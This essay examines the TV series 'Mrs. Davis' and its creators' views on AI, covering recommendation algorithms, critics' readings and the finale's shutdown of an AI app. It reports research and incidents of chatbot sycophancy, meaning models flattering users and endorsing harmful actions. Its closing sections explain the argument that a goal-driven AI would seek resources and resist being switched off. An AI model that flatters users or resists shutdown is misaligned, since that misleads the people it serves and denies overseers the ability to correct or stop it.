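The claim that AI is only good at the task it was built for has proved wrong. The clearest evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People also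 use Claude to write code and draft letters.

The proof also refutes the idea that software can only replicate what a human has already made. Mathematicians had been looking for this proof for more than 160 years, so although Alpöge guided the work, Claude had no finished proof to copy. The point about tasting holds up better, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but people have to decide whether a burger is delicious or a joke is funny. That makes it harder for AI to check whether it has succeeded at cooking or comedy.

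Lindelof was closer to the truth about flattery. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. This resembles the mistake in the finale, where the app pursues customer satisfaction instead of the customer's good.

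For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who had talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

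Lindelof's claim that algorithms can do nothing else is still too strong. Sydney had already shown this, and flattery would not have made Lean accept a false proof. But Lindelof and Hernandez had a good idea of what a sycophantic chatbot would sound like. The show's press notes, reprinted in the Golden Globes feature, include a letter from the app to its future users. In it, the app tells them that independence is lonely, promises "unconditional care", and says they look good in their jeans.

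## Is the show a warning about AI or an ambivalent portrait of it?

Lindelof's interviews support both readings. He said he hoped Simone would switch the app off, but also that he would happily pay a chatbot for therapy. In the finale Simone does switch it off, although by then she knows that the worst things she had believed about it were false.

### Doing evil without being evil

At the Austin festival, Lindelof said algorithms "undeniably" do evil things, but he left open whether that makes them evil. He said people program them, and "We're primarily evil, I think." Bullard also quotes his example of the YouTube software that picks the next video based on signs that a viewer will keep watching, even if the videos lead that viewer down a rabbit hole. Lindelof joked that this was "inherently evil", because people would probably like an algorithm to point out that they had been watching for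 seven hours and ask if they wanted to go outside.

Lindelof was using "want" in two ways. He had just said that effective AIs give people exactly what they want, and someone who has watched YouTube for seven hours does want another video. That person may also want to be someone who stops after one. YouTube can easily measure the desire for another video, and it earns advertising money by satisfying it. The app had offered a reminder to take a break since 2018, but adults had to turn it on themselves, which tends to support his point.

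Lindelof had a similar worry about his own industry. In /Film's *Damon Lindelof On Mrs. Davis, The State Of Streaming, And More*, he says streaming services want programmes that lead subscribers to watch more programmes. The scariest part for him was that an algorithm infers what he likes from where he pauses or rewinds. He was talking about Netflix, but Peacock, which paid for *Mrs. Davis*, is also a streaming service.

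### Panic, then relief

The strongest evidence that the show is a warning is in the Los Angeles Times. Lindelof told Merchant that Simone was a way of asking whether someone could decide if "this thing should be turned on or off". He then said he hoped she would turn it off, "Because we need someone to do that for us." This hope is odd because the app attracted people by making their decisions for them, and Simone would be making one for four billion users.

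Merchant had spent three years on a book about the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. They knew their machines well and attacked the ones that employers were using to cut wages and turn out poor cloth, though people now use the word for anyone who is afraid of technology. Merchant thought Simone was a Luddite in the original sense, and Lindelof and Hernandez were delighted with the comparison.

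Lindelof explained it by describing how losing phone signal brings ten minutes of panic, then relief. He said the Luddites wanted that relief, along with "a reconnection to nature, a reconnection to each other." This is poor history, since the Luddites mainly wanted decent pay and some control over their work. They were fighting their employers, whereas someone who can't put down a phone is partly fighting a habit. The writers who went on strike that May had more in common with the Luddites, because they feared that studios would use AI to pay them less.

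Lindelof also said that every parent he talked to felt that they and their children spent too much time on screens and didn't know how to get control. "We don't have the institutional power," he said. He thought people were so resigned that no one was even arguing for a life with fewer devices. That was too gloomy, because in December 2025 Australia's government used the kind of power he thought parents lacked and began requiring the big social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Lindelof did not ask for such a law.

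### What he liked about AI

Lindelof did not oppose AI in general. According to Hunter, he said in Austin that he was "cautiously entertained" by it and that technology could be a valuable tool. He told Merchant that AI was like a hammer, which can build a house or "bash someone's brains in". He was open to "interesting half-measures" in television, such as using ChatGPT to seed ideas in a writers' room. He also said that ChatGPT doesn't want anything, including to make films.

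The hammer comparison fits a writer who asks ChatGPT for ten ideas and throws away nine, but it doesn't fit YouTube. A hammer isn't designed to keep its owner hammering, and its manufacturer can't change what it does after selling it. Lindelof said of AI, "It's in our hands", but the parents he had described felt their phones were out of their control.

Lindelof was most openly torn in The Daily Beast's *Nuns, Nazis, and Magic*, where he described AI as useful to him as a customer but a threat to him as a writer. He said that if he could only afford $25 an hour for therapy and a bot was good at it, he would be "down for that". But his therapist would then have to match the bot's price or be better than it, which made him think that AI was coming for writers too.

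In the same interview, Lindelof returned to the groceries that he and Hernandez had worried about in 2020. A well-informed algorithm would have said there was no need to disinfect them. He thought this answer would have overlooked the emotional effect of the ritual, which made people feel safe when they were powerless. This is a strange complaint from someone who also objected to algorithms that tell people what they want to hear, since the ritual was a false comfort and the algorithm's answer would have been true. He seems to have wanted an adviser who knew the facts and understood why a frightened person was asking. A tactful doctor can do this, and a chatbot can at least say that wiping down groceries is unnecessary but harmless.

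Lindelof also told NPR, in the Alabama Public Radio transcript, that AI gets "a bad rap" in fiction because it only ever steals the nuclear codes, enslaves humanity or pushes an astronaut out into space. He and Hernandez wondered whether an AI might want what people want, "to be seen and to be loved". This was partly a storytelling preference. He wanted a break from dark television after *Watchmen* and the start of the pandemic, so the app's politeness is weak evidence of how he expected real AI to behave. Hunter also quotes him as saying that the writers' room had to consider what a "malevolent AI" would look like, although his first question in 2020 had been about a benevolent app.

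### Simone's opinion and the writers'

Bullard writes that the series deliberately avoids copying its two creators' differing views. Hernandez said the show was "really going to be Simone's point of view". He summed up her choice in the first episode as whether AI is good or bad, and the writers had to answer as Simone would. So when she calls the app a menace, she isn't necessarily speaking for either creator.

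Hernandez was more hopeful. She told Johnston that people had to be careful how they used such a powerful device, including against each other, but that it could "continue to make us better people". But she also told Merchant that the series came from an anxiety that the world could get to this place.

Johnston asked the cast whether they would use the app if it existed, and most said yes. Gilpin gave Simone's side of the argument, saying it was not good to have every answer in your pocket, "because maybe then you stop asking the big questions."

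### What Simone learns before she decides

When the series begins, Simone's two main charges against the app are that it killed her father and that it persuades people to die in exchange for wings, but both turn out to be wrong.

According to Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained*, her father, Monty, faked his death with the app's help. He was embarrassed to have worked with the thing that was ruining magic. The app did not kill him, though. He died, possibly of a heart attack, while hiding inside a piano at his own funeral, planning to burst out.

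The expiration dates don't kill anyone either. When Wiley's date arrives, he puts on a white robe and enters a pyramid in the desert, where a handler insists he will die on a roller coaster. The ride resembles the Euthanasia Coaster, which Julijonas Urbonas designed in 2010 while studying at the Royal College of Art. The design's seven loops, each smaller than the last, would starve a rider's brain of oxygen. Wiley suspects a bluff and loses confidence when he sees the ride, but he goes through with it and survives. Digital Trends says the dates lead only to a "personal awakening".

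This makes the app much less monstrous, since it seems to know that death is bad for its users. But it has also let people believe for years that they had signed their lives away, so Simone still has good reason not to trust it.

The rules of the Grail force Simone to take the app's good side seriously. Connolly explains that she can't destroy the cup if she drinks from it for a selfish reason, and hatred of the app counts as one. She drinks only after her Mother Superior reminds her of the good the app has done. Drinking turns the Grail to dust and frees Jesus from the diner, so she will never see him in person again.

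### Why she turns it off anyway

The app talks to Simone for the last time through her mother, Celeste. It asks whether every mother's purpose is to protect her child from pain. Simone says that nobody can avoid pain, and that a mother's job is to help when it comes. She tells the app that it was made to satisfy people, not to care about them.

Hernandez was "terrified" of this scene and the production shot it twice, according to Looper's *Mrs. Davis' Creators Were 'Terrified' Of This Simone & Celeste Scene*. She wanted the decision to feel difficult. In her paraphrase, Simone thanks the app for what it gave people and tells it, "But, we got this now."

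Simone has better reasons not to love the app than to turn it off. The app says it has ended war and fed everyone. If that is true, people may starve after she turns it off, and a hungry person has little reason to mind whether the thing providing the food cares about them. She also turns it off without asking the other users.

Nicholas Russell makes a better case for her in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He argues that people have to practise virtue independently, and he asks what has happened to conscience if strangers need an app to make them kinder. The objection applies even to an app that does only good, because its users might never learn to be good without it. Still, an end to war is a large benefit to weigh against that objection.

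The app keeps its promise. It accepts its harshest critic's verdict because it has decided that only she can judge it fairly, and then it asks her to rate her customer experience from one to five.

Its users cope badly. They stare at blank phones, a car crashes, and someone abandons a shopping trolley in a car park. Hernandez, the more hopeful of the two writers, told Connolly that she wrote this part, the bleakest few minutes of the ending, without Lindelof. The scene supports both readings. People have become helpless without the app, which is what Simone feared, but they have also lost something they relied on every day.

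Lindelof's remark about phone signal suggests a kinder interpretation. He said relief comes right after panic, and the finale ends while most people are still panicking. Gilpin compared Simone's position to "the first day out of rehab". She also thought it would have made sense for Simone to turn to an AI after losing the comfort of seeing Jesus.

The last shot is of a windmill that users had been powering in shifts by pedalling an exercise bike. The last of them has already left the building, but the windmill is still turning slightly when the screen goes black. Owen Harris, who directed the episode, told Connolly that the cause might be the breeze, something spiritual or something mechanical, and that viewers should decide for themselves. Joy had put the app's code on a public site where other programmers could change it, so a copy could plausibly have survived. Harris would not rule that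 out, and in TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* he questions what it means to have "turned her off."

Harris did not know whether he agreed with Simone's decision to shut down the app. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Director Discusses the Finale’s Roller Coaster Ending*, he says he loved that viewers would no longer be shouting for her to do it by the time she did. Lindelof had hoped for the shutdown, but the finale he co-wrote makes it hard for viewers to cheer her decision.

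### How critics read it

Merchant thought the series made a case for refusal by reminding people that they could reject a technology altogether, without first having to argue about how to use it well. He also noticed how hard that would be when the audience at the Hollywood premiere had their phones out within seconds of the lights coming on.

Berman (2023), in *Damon Lindelof’s Mrs. Davis Is a Wild Allegory of Faith*, also saw a clear verdict in the show and disliked its clarity. She found the treatment of Christianity open to interpretation but the judgment on technology as a god "thuddingly obvious". That is a fair description of Simone's decision to destroy the app, which the first episode announces as her goal, but it is less fair to the episodes leading up to that decision, since the app becomes more sympathetic as Simone gets closer to destroying it.

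Other critics thought the series was mostly about people. The New Republic's *Mrs. Davis Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* compares it to the work of researchers such as the linguist Emily Bender, who worry less about machines rebelling than about companies exploiting workers and taking data. The comparison is limited because no owner profits from the app in the show. The magazine is more convincing about the users, who risk losing their autonomy "or any desire for it", since people who no longer want to choose won't complain about having no choice. Russell similarly thought the writers undercut the severity of AI, and that a system's rules are only as good as the people who know when not to apply them.

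The strike encouraged a narrower reading. Primetimer's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis Tries to Zany Up Our Boring Dystopia* takes the show's central argument to be that stories made by AI will be bad, and the danger to be that AI will be boring, full of clichés and inclined to coddle people. Rowles (2023), in *The Joyfully Bonkers 'Mrs. Davis' Finale Is the Anti-Algorithm*, called the series some of the best proof imaginable that AI should never replace writers. The series does prove that people can write something very strange, but studios also make a lot of ordinary television, and they could still replace writers with software that produces it.

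TheWrap's *‘Mrs. Davis’ Review* finds little message in the show. Its critic complains that the series says little about dependence on devices and algorithms, and that the app comes and goes as the story needs it. The complaint is partly fair, because viewers see people talking to the app all day but rarely learn what it tells them, and so must take its appeal mostly on trust. Tallerico, who had seen the whole season, wasn't sure Lindelof and Hernandez had an answer to whether it matters if "God or Alexa" wins, but he was glad they had asked.

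### An app that lets itself be switched off

Lindelof's worries differed from the fear that people could lose control of AI. The New Republic quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote in 2023 that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted all development to stop.

Lindelof asked NPR why AI would want to kill us. Researchers who share Yudkowsky's fear would reply that an AI could have a reason to kill people without hating them. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. People who tried to stop it would be in the way of that goal.

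*Mrs. Davis* leaves out the problem of an AI that resists being shut down. The app has the wrong goal and billions of people who will do what it says, yet it allows a nun who despises it to shut it down. Safety researchers don't know how to guarantee that an AI like this would allow that. Lindelof worried about software that sells people things and makes them dependent, which it could do even if its owners controlled it perfectly. The two concerns overlap, though. Some researchers fear that people will hand over so many decisions to machines that they can't take them back, even if no machine resists. The chaos after the shutdown is a small, comic version of that.

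Lindelof did not propose a policy on AI. Merchant compared Simone's mission to the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month pause in AI development, but Lindelof doesn't mention the letter in the column. Hoping that Simone turns off the app in the show does not imply wanting real laboratories to stop work.

By 2024 he was describing Simone's choice more neutrally. He told the Peabody Awards podcast that the series gave a nun the power to decide whether to kill an AI God, and that she had to ask whether people were better off with or without it. "That's the choice we all have to make now," he said. He knew many people were frightened of where AI would lead, but he was "also curious about its benefits".

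Simone only had to choose once, though. Lindelof said that everyone else makes "a million little decisions" about whether to rely on technology, and each can seem too small to worry about. He could only hope that algorithms deserved that trust. He had asked in 2020 what it would take for him to trust an app, and he still had no answer. When the host asked for parting advice, he recommended paper books and the company of friends and family.
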